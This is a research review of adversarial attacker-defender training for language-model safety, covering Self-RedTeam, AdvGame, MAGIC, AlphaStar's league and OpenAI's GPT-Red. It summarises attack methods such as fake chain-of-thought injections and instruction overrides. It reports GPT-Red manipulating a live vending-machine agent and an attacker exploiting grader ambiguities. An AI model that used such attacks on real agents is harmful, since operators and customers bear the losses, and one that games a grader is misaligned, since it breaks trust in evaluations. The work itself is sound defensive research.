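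In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues measured the dot product of the two roles' gradients, using two adapters on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. They compared the gradients one episode at a time, after converting them into changes to the shared base model. On malicious prompts, the average cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths) was about −0.005, roughly one standard error from zero. They describe this as a collision, but for gradients of equal length it would reduce each role's progress by only half a percent.

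That doesn't rule out stronger interference elsewhere. Gradients from single episodes are noisy, and noise moves their cosine similarity towards zero. The adapters were also trained separately, so their gradients may differ from those of a model like Self-RedTeam's, which uses all the same weights for both roles.

Even with separate weights, the attacker and defender aren't independent, because every change in the attacker changes the prompts the defender learns from. La Malfa and colleagues prove that with separate weights, a small enough training step never weakens the defender against the current attacker. They add that this result doesn't guarantee convergence or safety.

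### Refusing to play the attacker

A safety-trained model may treat an instruction to write a jailbreak as a harmful request and refuse it. Llama 3.1 often did this in Self-RedTeam, and *MAGIC* reports a high refusal rate for the same model. Each refusal wastes an exchange, since the defender receives no attack to learn from.

Separate weights let a developer change the attacker without changing the defender. Paulus and colleagues pair Llama with an attacker whose refusals have been removed. *MAGIC* first trains the attacker, with supervision, on 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests in 20 styles, including role-play, slang, appeals to authority, ciphers and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the reasoning that leads from each request to its rewrite. The attacker is also trained on 20,000 harmless requests that another model has rewritten to look suspicious.

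If the attacker and defender share weights, either repair would also change the defender. When Liu and colleagues started from a Llama model without refusals, the shared model generated attacks more readily but refused more harmless requests than the ordinary Llama did.

The objection is weaker for Qwen models. Self-RedTeam's Qwen attackers almost never refused, so refusal can't explain any advantage that separate weights have on Qwen.

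### Whether an able attacker must be an unsafe defender

Paulus and colleagues say in a footnote that a model capable of writing harmful attacks "will necessarily be unsafe when used as a Defender model". They are presumably worried that users could give the released model the attacker's instructions. If the model still follows them, anyone who copies or guesses the wording can use it to write jailbreaks.

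This weakness is real, but "necessarily" overstates it. A model can behave differently under different instructions. A company can try to block the attacker's instructions while it hosts the model itself, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Writing an attack also differs from answering one, because a disguised request for dangerous instructions doesn't contain those instructions. Self-RedTeam's Qwen models wrote attacks nearly every time they were prompted to during training, yet they became harder to jailbreak on every test Liu and colleagues ran.

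Using separate weights doesn't necessarily remove the defender's ability to attack. When Paulus and colleagues defend Qwen, the defender and attacker start as the same model, so the defender keeps the attacker's initial skill unless training happens to teach it to refuse requests to write attacks. Giving the trained defender the attacker's instructions would test this directly. Separate weights do ensure that training never rewards the defender for writing attacks, and they let the developer release the defender while keeping the attacker private.

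### Two adapters on one frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues' Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play comes closest to changing only the weights. It keeps Self-RedTeam's role prompts, seed dataset, judge and reward objective, but freezes the model and trains one adapter for each role. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much narrower matrices. The largest version adds about 250 million parameters, or 2%, to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and takes five hours to train on three H200 GPUs.

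The table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5, in percentages. The first four test columns give the attack success rate (ASR). XSTest measures the share of harmless requests the model answers, and the last column averages five reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest, harmless | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
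| 3B | Shared weights | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| 3B | Two adapters | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| 7B | None | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| 7B | Shared weights | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| 7B | Two adapters | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| 14B | None | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 | 87.4 |
| 14B | Shared weights | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
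| 14B | Two adapters | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

The two-adapter defender is ahead on all seven measures at 3B when three further tests with plain harmful requests are included. At 7B the methods are about level, and at 14B the shared-weight defender is ahead on five of the seven. Larger models may have more room to keep the two roles' updates separate, or the advantage at 3B may come from freezing the base model rather than from separating the roles. Self-RedTeam updates every weight, and the 3B model's score on a common-sense test fell from 69.9% to 50.3%, while training with adapters left the score unchanged. Testing a single adapter in both roles would distinguish these explanations, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report such a test.

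They also tried several adapter sizes and training lengths, and for each model the table shows one of the settings that did best on these same tests. With a larger adapter, the 7B model collapsed late in training and then failed nearly every test.

Separating the weights made a clearer difference to the attackers. La Malfa and colleagues tested each attacker on 100 harmful goals against the untrained Qwen model, with GPT-5.4 as judge. At 3B parameters, the adapter attacker succeeded 35% of the time and the shared-weight attacker 18%. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%.

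Part of the gap at 3B comes from the shared-weight attacker's lack of basic competence. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, it often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of writing the prompt. At 7B it usually wrote usable attacks, but they were transparent and short, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251 for the adapter attacker. Both faults could come from interference between the roles or from the general damage caused by retraining every weight.

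La Malfa and colleagues then tested each method's attacker against the other's defender. Adapter attackers beat shared-weight defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while shared-weight attackers beat adapter defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. They conclude that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive. But the shared-weight defenders also faced the stronger attackers, so it helps to compare each result with the same attacker's success against the untrained model:

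- The shared-weight defender cut the adapter attacker's success from 35% to 17% at 3B, and from 24% to 18% at 7B.
- The adapter defender cut the shared-weight attacker's success from 18% to 6% at 3B, and from 9% to 6% at 7B.

The adapter defenders do somewhat better in relative terms, though at 7B their improvement is three attacks out of 100. The adapter attacker's clear lead at 7B also didn't produce a clearly better defender on the standard benchmarks.

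The two-adapter method also works on newer and larger models. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues trained attacker and defender adapters on attacks that split a harmful goal across several turns. On goals held out from training, Qwen3.6's trained attacker raised the attack success rate against the untrained defender from 17% to 29%. Its trained defender lowered the untrained attacker's rate from 17% to 7.7%. The trained Gemma 4 defender lowered the rate from 63% to 48.5%, but it refused 10.6% of harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak test, up from 0.1%. The experiments didn't include a shared-weight version, so they don't show that separating the roles caused the gains.

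### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues call their method AdvGame. It trains two complete models, and it replaces Self-RedTeam's numerical scores with comparisons between pairs of texts:

1. The attacker receives a seed request, along with a label that marks it as harmful or harmless, and rewrites it in two ways.
2. A judge checks whether each rewrite keeps the seed's meaning. An unfaithful rewrite loses to a faithful one.
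3. The defender, which sees neither the seed nor the label, writes two answers to each faithful rewrite.
4. The judge picks the better answer in each pair. For a harmless seed, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed, it is the better "deflection", which engages with the user and offers safe related information without the dangerous details. Flat refusals rate lower.
5. The judge compares the two rewrites by their winning answers, with the criteria swapped: compliance for harmful seeds and deflection for harmless ones.

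Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a winning text w and a losing text l, the loss is −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]), where π is the probability the model gives a text, π₀ is the probability its starting version gave, and σ is the logistic function. Lowering the loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and β, which is 0.1 in AdvGame, controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting version. The texts are generated by a copy of each model whose weights are a running average of its recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

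The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, including versions of AdvGame with one part changed. The first three test columns are attack success rates, and ArenaHard measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o judged harmfulness in these tests, so the figures aren't comparable with those for the adapters.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
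| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker never learns to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam, but much of its lead depends on the comparisons and the averaging. Without the averaging, it does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three safety tests. Training the attacker matters less. When the attacker learned only the output format, the attack success rate doubled on WildJailbreak but hardly changed on HarmBench.

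The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It uses numerical scores and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, but keeps the separate models and swapped rewards. Moving from Self-RedTeam to this version accounts for more than half of AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak, but less than a fifth on HarmBench and DAN. The rewards and the training judge also changed, so separate weights alone don't explain that part of the lead.

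The results on Llama 3.1 8B are more mixed. AdvGame lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, compared with 11.5% for Self-RedTeam. It also raised the ArenaHard score from 33.6% to 41.0%, while Self-RedTeam lowered it to 13.6%. But Self-RedTeam did better on DAN, with an attack success rate of 32.3% compared with AdvGame's 42.0%. Both methods also made Llama refuse more than a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the Llama attacker, which they think produces too narrow a range of harmless prompts that look like attacks.

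AdvGame's Qwen defender held up well against PAIR, an attack that adapts to the defender by refining its prompts. PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense, succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in natural language, and its attacker never produces strings like GCG's in training.

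### MAGIC

MAGIC also trains two complete models, but in turns. After the attacker's warm-up, the models alternate every 15 steps, starting with the defender, and each trains against a frozen opponent. The defender gains 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It gains or loses another half point depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker receives the opposite, plus or minus half a point for its formatting. MAGIC uses no KL penalty.

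*MAGIC* tests the method on Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, the classifier that also supplied the training rewards. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, then the shares of harmless WildJailbreak and XSTest requests that the model answered, and finally the AlpacaEval 2 score for ordinary conversation.

| Training | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless | AlpacaEval 2 |
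|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 98.0 | 90.4 | 34.3 |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| MAGIC without the attacker's warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| MAGIC with a frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Defender alone, on plain requests | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |

Every simplified version resisted WildJailbreak better than the full method did, but also refused many more of its harmless requests. The warm-up and the changing attacker therefore seem to make the model more useful. Each row shows only one balance between safety and helpfulness, so a frozen attacker might do as well as the full method if the developer adjusted the rewards to discourage refusal.

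MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam is smaller against attackers that adapt to the 7B model. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 54.7% of the time against MAGIC and 66.9% against Self-RedTeam, and the multi-turn attack X-Teaming achieved 85.4% of its goals against MAGIC and 89.9% against Self-RedTeam. At 14B, MAGIC's safety came with a larger tradeoff. Its WildJailbreak rate was 7.6%, compared with 40.2% for Self-RedTeam, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1% to 31.0% while Self-RedTeam's rose to 42.5%.

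### What changes along with the weights

AdvGame and MAGIC both beat Self-RedTeam by wide margins on standard benchmarks, but they differ from it in much more than their weights:

| System | Weights in training | Attacker's starting point | Rewards | Judge in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One shared set | Same model as the defender | Zero-sum, with small penalties | WildGuard |
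| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | Two adapters | Same model as the defender | As in Self-RedTeam | WildGuard |
| AdvGame | Two full models | Same model for Qwen, refusals removed for Llama | Pairwise, with swapped goals | Qwen2.5-32B or a 70B Llama |
| MAGIC | Two full models | Instruction-tuned model after a warm-up | Zero-sum, plus format | Qwen3Guard |

Each of these differences could affect the result. *MAGIC* also trains the defender with reinforcement learning alone, while Self-RedTeam adds supervised examples of harmless conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues also chose separate weights, but that choice alone is not evidence that shared weights would have done worse.

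Wang and colleagues found that splitting Safety Self-Play into two models weakened the defender, which conflicts with the adapter experiments, at least for small models. In Safety Self-Play, learning from both roles' examples may help more than any interference between the roles hurts. The adapter method also protects the original model from damage, which may matter more than separating the roles.

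These experiments test whether the attacker and defender should share weight updates. They are not evidence against using an attacker related to the defender, because in nearly all of them the two still derive from the same original model.

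## The case for many opponents instead of one

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC pair one attacker with one defender. Some researchers think the variety of opponents matters more than whether the attacker and defender are copies of each other. An attacker facing only one defender can win with a single trick, and a defender facing only one attacker just has to stop the tricks that attacker currently uses. Training against opponents with different strengths makes both shortcuts less effective. DeepMind used this idea to train StarCraft agents in 2019, and OpenAI applied it to red teaming in 2026.

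### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. A strategy that beats some opponents often loses to others, so the game is strongly non-transitive. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing it. Because ordinary self-play can cycle without making progress, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a "league" of many opponents.

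Every agent in the league began by imitating people. One network for each race learned to predict players' actions, using a collection of 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then started from those weights and trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent, and the league grew to almost 900 players. There were three types of agent:

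| Type | Number | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy | Returns to the imitation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and past players of every type | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if it wins too rarely | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every copy |
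| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After a quarter of copies, at random |

Only the main agents have to become good all-round players. A main exploiter looks for faults in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. An exploiter can succeed with one narrow strategy that would lose to most other opponents. Resetting it makes it more likely to find a different strategy instead of refining the old one.

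The exploiters therefore start from the same model as their targets but don't share their current weights. A reset returns an exploiter to the imitation stage, while the main agent it attacks may have trained for weeks beyond that point. The arrangement resembles training two copies separately, except that one is repeatedly reset.

AlphaStar shows that related opponents can find useful weaknesses even when they are not current copies of the target. Vinyals and colleagues did not compare them with exploiters of unrelated origin, so the results don't show whether common ancestry helped. Some of the league's variety also came from human games, because main agents earned extra reward for following strategies drawn at random from them. In a smaller experiment, removing all human data from training reduced an agent's rating from 1540 to 149.

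### Choosing opponents by win rate

A main agent plays 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and earlier main players that it can no longer beat. If it has no such opponents, it uses those games for self-play.

If the agent chose its past opponents at random, it would waste many games on players it always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead use "prioritised fictitious self-play". Agent A meets opponent B with probability

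f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. The function f turns a win rate x into a weight. The usual choice, f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the opponents that A finds hardest, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. The alternative, f_var(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near A's own level. Main exploiters use f_var when they play past versions of the main agents, and main agents use it when they are struggling, since an agent that almost always loses gets little guidance on how to improve.

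The table shows how often an agent would meet three invented opponents under each rule:

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | f_hard with p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Choosing opponents with equal probability trains an agent to do well on average, while f_hard pushes it to improve its worst results. Suppose a developer keeps 100 past attackers, and the defender stops 99 of them 98% of the time but always fails against the last one. The average attack success rate is only about 3%, but an outsider who found the last attacker's method would succeed every time. The defender would face that attacker in about 96% of its training under f_hard with p = 2, compared with 1% under equal probability.

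### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simplified version of the game, with one map and one race. The first results column gives the main agents' Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. The second compares whole leagues, each using its least exploitable mixture of players, and higher scores are better.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Performance of the whole league |
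|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. They also increased the compute needed, because each exploiter is another agent to train.

A second experiment left out the exploiters and varied how the main agents chose opponents. It measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

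| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past players, equal chances | 1143 | About 70% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1273 | About 70% |
| Half current agents, half prioritised past players | 1540 | 71% |

An agent trained with ordinary self-play reached almost the same rating as one trained with the mixed method but forgot much more, which the rating alone would not have shown. Playing only past opponents prevented most of the forgetting, but the agent learned much more slowly.

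Vinyals and colleagues searched the full league for cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found about 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the league seems to have made steady progress by keeping narrow strategies available as opponents.

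The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that were kept out of their training. In online matches against people, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players. However, Vinyals and colleagues say these matches don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is, because the players didn't know they were facing it and couldn't study it over many games. Strong Go programs later lost to agents trained to exploit them, and attackers can study a released language model in the same way.

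The choice of exploiters can still be improved. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's exploiters at finding weaknesses.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and uses only internally. It mainly writes prompt injections, though it also trains on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues call its training self-play, but the attacker and its defenders have separate weights. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and also trained against it, so at least one opponent had the same starting weights.

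GPT-Red revises its attacks based on how the defender responds, as a human tester would. It can write files and run code, and it has a tool that sends a draft attack to the defender and returns the response. Wallace and colleagues tested the tool with an untrained attacker and found that revising one attack over several queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

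Each training iteration has seven steps:

1. The training program selects a scenario, which includes a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will appear, such as in a web page that the defender opens, and gives the attacker a goal, such as deleting files or leaking a password. It also tells the attacker some of what a real adversary might know, usually including the user's latest message.
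3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The program discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid one earns 0.
5. It inserts the attack at the chosen point and lets the defender continue its task from there.
6. It scores both models. The attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
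7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check stops the attacker from winning in ways a real outsider could not. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a few files that anyone could have altered, and some scenarios also limit the attack's length or format. In jailbreak training, the program rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. It also rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

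These checks don't remove every fault in the scoring. One attacker in OpenAI's experiments specialised in edge cases where the rules or the automatic grader were ambiguous. For example, if the rules banned unusual symbols, it could prompt the defender to answer in Chinese, which the grader would count as a violation. Training against many defenders would not fix this, because the fault is in the grader they share.

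The two rewards are usually not exact opposites. A defender that answers with gibberish fails the user's task and loses reward, but the attacker gains nothing unless it achieves its own goal. This avoids the problem with zero-sum rewards that Paulus and colleagues identified.

GPT-Red trained on all of OpenAI's red-teaming scenarios, including web browsing, email, programming and images that contain hidden instructions. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve GPT-Red's general abilities. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

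### Why many defenders could produce varied attacks

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders, especially defenders good at stopping different attacks, encouraged the attacker to search for each one's particular weaknesses.

In one experiment, researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, so the attacker had learned to tailor at least some of them to its target.

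Query access is important here. In the three-trick game described earlier, an attacker that always faces the role-play defence needs only splitting. Suppose it now faces each defence a third of the time:

- If it cannot tell which defence it faces, every trick earns 0 on average, so it has no reason to learn more than one.
- If it can identify the defence by sending a few test prompts, it can choose the right trick each time and earn +1. It then needs all three.

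A larger group of defenders rewards variety in attacks only if the defenders have different weaknesses and the attacker can tell them apart. If one attack reliably worked on every defender, the attacker could still settle on it. Two models with very different defences could therefore encourage more variety than nine slightly different versions of the same model.

Related opponents can also be varied. All the defenders that Wallace and colleagues identify are OpenAI models, yet some attacks worked on one and failed on another. The nine-defender experiment doesn't show that a group of related models offers as much variety as a group of unrelated ones. It also doesn't show how much of the variety came from the extra opponents, because there is no matching single-defender run with published figures.

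### When the two sides learned together

The clearest evidence for training both sides together comes from smaller controlled runs. OpenAI started the attacker from an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender from a smaller GPT-5 model. The attacker had to make the defender disobey instructions from a higher-priority source, such as a developer's rule against revealing a PIN.

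The attacker would find a strategy that worked, use it with increasing success until the defender learned to stop it, and then try something else. Its early attacks were simple attempts to override the rules. Later ones were more elaborate, such as the "fake chain of thought", which imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts.

To test whether these changes were real progress, Wallace and colleagues also saved versions of both models during training and tried each attacker against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders, which suggests they kept their old skills while learning new ones. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose fairly steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, even one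 that could use queries to refine its attacks.

Attacker-only training worked less well. The attacker became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others, and it was more likely to end up using only one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues don't publish the figures for this comparison.

These results support co-training more directly than having many opponents. OpenAI seems to have used just one defender in the controlled runs, yet the attacker kept finding new strategies. So having one opponent doesn't inevitably cause the collapse reported in other single-defender runs.

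### How OpenAI used GPT-Red in production

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the two models did not learn alongside each other in the same way. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had played the same role for previous models. Each new, stronger GPT model could then help train the next attacker.

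This cycle is much slower than co-training in a controlled run, where the attacker can respond to a new defence as soon as the defender learns it. In production, an attacker's weights might not adapt to a new model's defences until the next generation. GPT-Red can still use queries to revise its attacks without changing its weights, so the delay affects its learning more than the range of attacks it can try.

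OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red is unclear about several parts of this process:

- One section describes the defenders as training "simultaneously" with GPT-Red, while another says GPT-Red trained on "past defender models" up to GPT-5.5. Both could be true if the defenders began as past models and continued learning, but Wallace and colleagues don't say so. The nine-defender experiment used frozen models.
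- It doesn't say how many defenders the final run used or how it chose between them. A rule like AlphaStar's would concentrate on the defenders that GPT-Red found hardest.
- It doesn't say whether GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 while generating its training attacks, or whether it prepared them against older models.
- The paper dates the use of earlier attackers from GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement dates it from GPT-5.3.

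The experiments also include no attacker from another developer or another line of models. Without that control, GPT-Red's success could be due to the line of models it comes from, its general ability, its access to the defenders or the amount of training.

A model descended from GPT-5.5 might be unusually good at imitating the reasoning of other GPT models, which could help it find attacks that use a fake chain of thought. But Wallace and colleagues report that this kind of attack works on a wide range of models, and another research group discovered it independently. Shared ancestry may have made the attack easier to find, but it may not have been necessary.

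### Populations of attackers

GPT-Red had many defenders so that the attacker would learn more tricks. A developer can also give one defender many attackers, as AlphaStar's league does with its exploiters. ARLAS, which a different Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language-model agent against a population of past attackers.

Keeping past attackers addresses forgetting, because an old attacker can still exploit a defender that loses its resistance to an old trick. Safety Self-Play has a similar aim but stores failed goals and prompts instead of complete attackers. A stored attacker takes up more memory, but it can write new prompts for new goals, so the defender can't simply memorise its old ones. Because a stored attacker stays frozen, training still needs a current attacker to find weaknesses in the latest defence.

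Wallace and colleagues hope that one attacker, if varied enough, can replace many specialists. That would be simpler to run, but the defender would face only the attacks that attacker had learned to try. Each of AlphaStar's exploiters could be narrow because the league kept all of their frozen copies. OpenAI's use of several generations of attackers may provide some of the same variety, though the paper doesn't test a single attacker against a league of specialists.

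### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives in outside content such as an email or web page. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%.

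The comparison with people doesn't separate the effect of GPT-Red's training from that of its starting model and tools. GPT-5.5, the starting model, did about as well as the human testers when it could submit only one attack without querying the defender. It did much better when it could query the defender and refine its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

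A second test isolates the effect of the training more clearly. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a programming agent based on GPT-5.4 mini on ten data-theft tasks. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation, then used its attacks on the live system. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows that its skills transfer to a real system, but OpenAI doesn't identify the model behind the agent, so the result is weak evidence of whether GPT-Red can attack other developers' models.

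### What happened to GPT-5.6

After training on GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI's models improved greatly in the company's tests. GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI highlighted, failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack comes from the user.

Indirect attacks worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that their average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6.

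OpenAI made some of the tests harder by keeping part of the data out of training. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each broad area of use, and all of agentic programming. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on each of these held-out tests. On its best test it resisted 89%, so about 11% still worked. These results are good evidence that its defences extend beyond the attacks it trained on.

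GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition dataset, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. These attacks came from outside GPT-Red's line of models, but they were fixed prompts written before GPT-5.6 existed. A person who could study GPT-5.6 and revise an attack would be a harder test.

Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain the improvement. OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested whether the model refused legitimate requests. But it doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several generations apart, so other changes in training could account for part of the gain. The controlled runs are better evidence that a learning attacker improves the defender, though they used a smaller model and fewer kinds of tasks.

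### Why one opponent was enough for Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam's attacker kept using varied tactics against a single opponent, while the attackers in OpenAI's early single-defender runs often did not. No experiment explains the difference, but the systems differ in several ways that could matter.

Self-RedTeam's attacker may have stayed varied because training had not yet changed it very much. Its runs took a few hours on four GPUs, and its attacks ended up only slightly more diverse than the untrained model's. OpenAI doesn't say how long its early runs lasted, but a longer run would give an attacker more time to find one highly successful trick and repeat it.

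Self-RedTeam also limits how much the attacker can narrow its range of attacks. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and the attacker has to rewrite thousands of different requests while preserving their meaning. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker can often reuse the same trick for many different instructions. For example, an attacker that learns to imitate a trusted source can keep the imitation and change only the command.

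How quickly the defender learns could also matter. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share weights and update at the same time, so an effective attack may not work for long. If OpenAI's early defenders learned more slowly than the attacker, they would have behaved more like frozen opponents. In Self-RedTeam's experiments, training against a frozen defender made the attacks much less varied.

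The difference may also come partly from how variety was measured. Liu and colleagues counted how often attacks used 35 known tactics. Wallace and colleagues describe a collapse onto "a narrow class of attack strategies" but give no comparable count. Two attackers that look equally varied by one measure could differ widely by the other.

Developers can also encourage exploration without adding opponents. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker against existing prompt-injection defences. Successful attacks on strong defences are rare at first, so the attacker may stop exploring before it finds one. PISmith counters this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for choosing words less predictably. It also gives extra weight to the few attacks that succeed. PISmith had the highest attack success rates in a comparison with seven other methods on 13 benchmarks.

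An attacker can express one trick in many ways, so unpredictable wording doesn't guarantee a wide range of strategies. But PISmith does show that an attacker can avoid getting stuck even when it trains against a single opponent. To measure what extra opponents add, a developer could train attackers against one, three and nine defenders, keeping the total number of exchanges, the scenarios and the exploration bonus the same.

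### GPT-6 and other work since July 2026

Two academic systems from late 2026 get their variety from other sources. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) starts both the attacker and the defender from Qwen3-8B. Before the two compete, the attacker learns from about 10,000 tasks that a Gemini model turned into attacks, in six categories with 13 subtypes. This gives the attacker a range of methods at the start but doesn't ensure that it keeps using them. The experiments compare co-training to training against a fixed attacker, so they test the value of an opponent that keeps learning rather than the value of having more opponents.

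*PIPETTE* (2026) separates attack and defence more completely. It runs the attacker against the starting version of the agent, collects the prompt injections, and uses them for adversarial training. This is closer to OpenAI's production process than to its controlled runs, because the model learns from attacks generated at an earlier stage.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra scales up the GPT-Red approach. Resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%.

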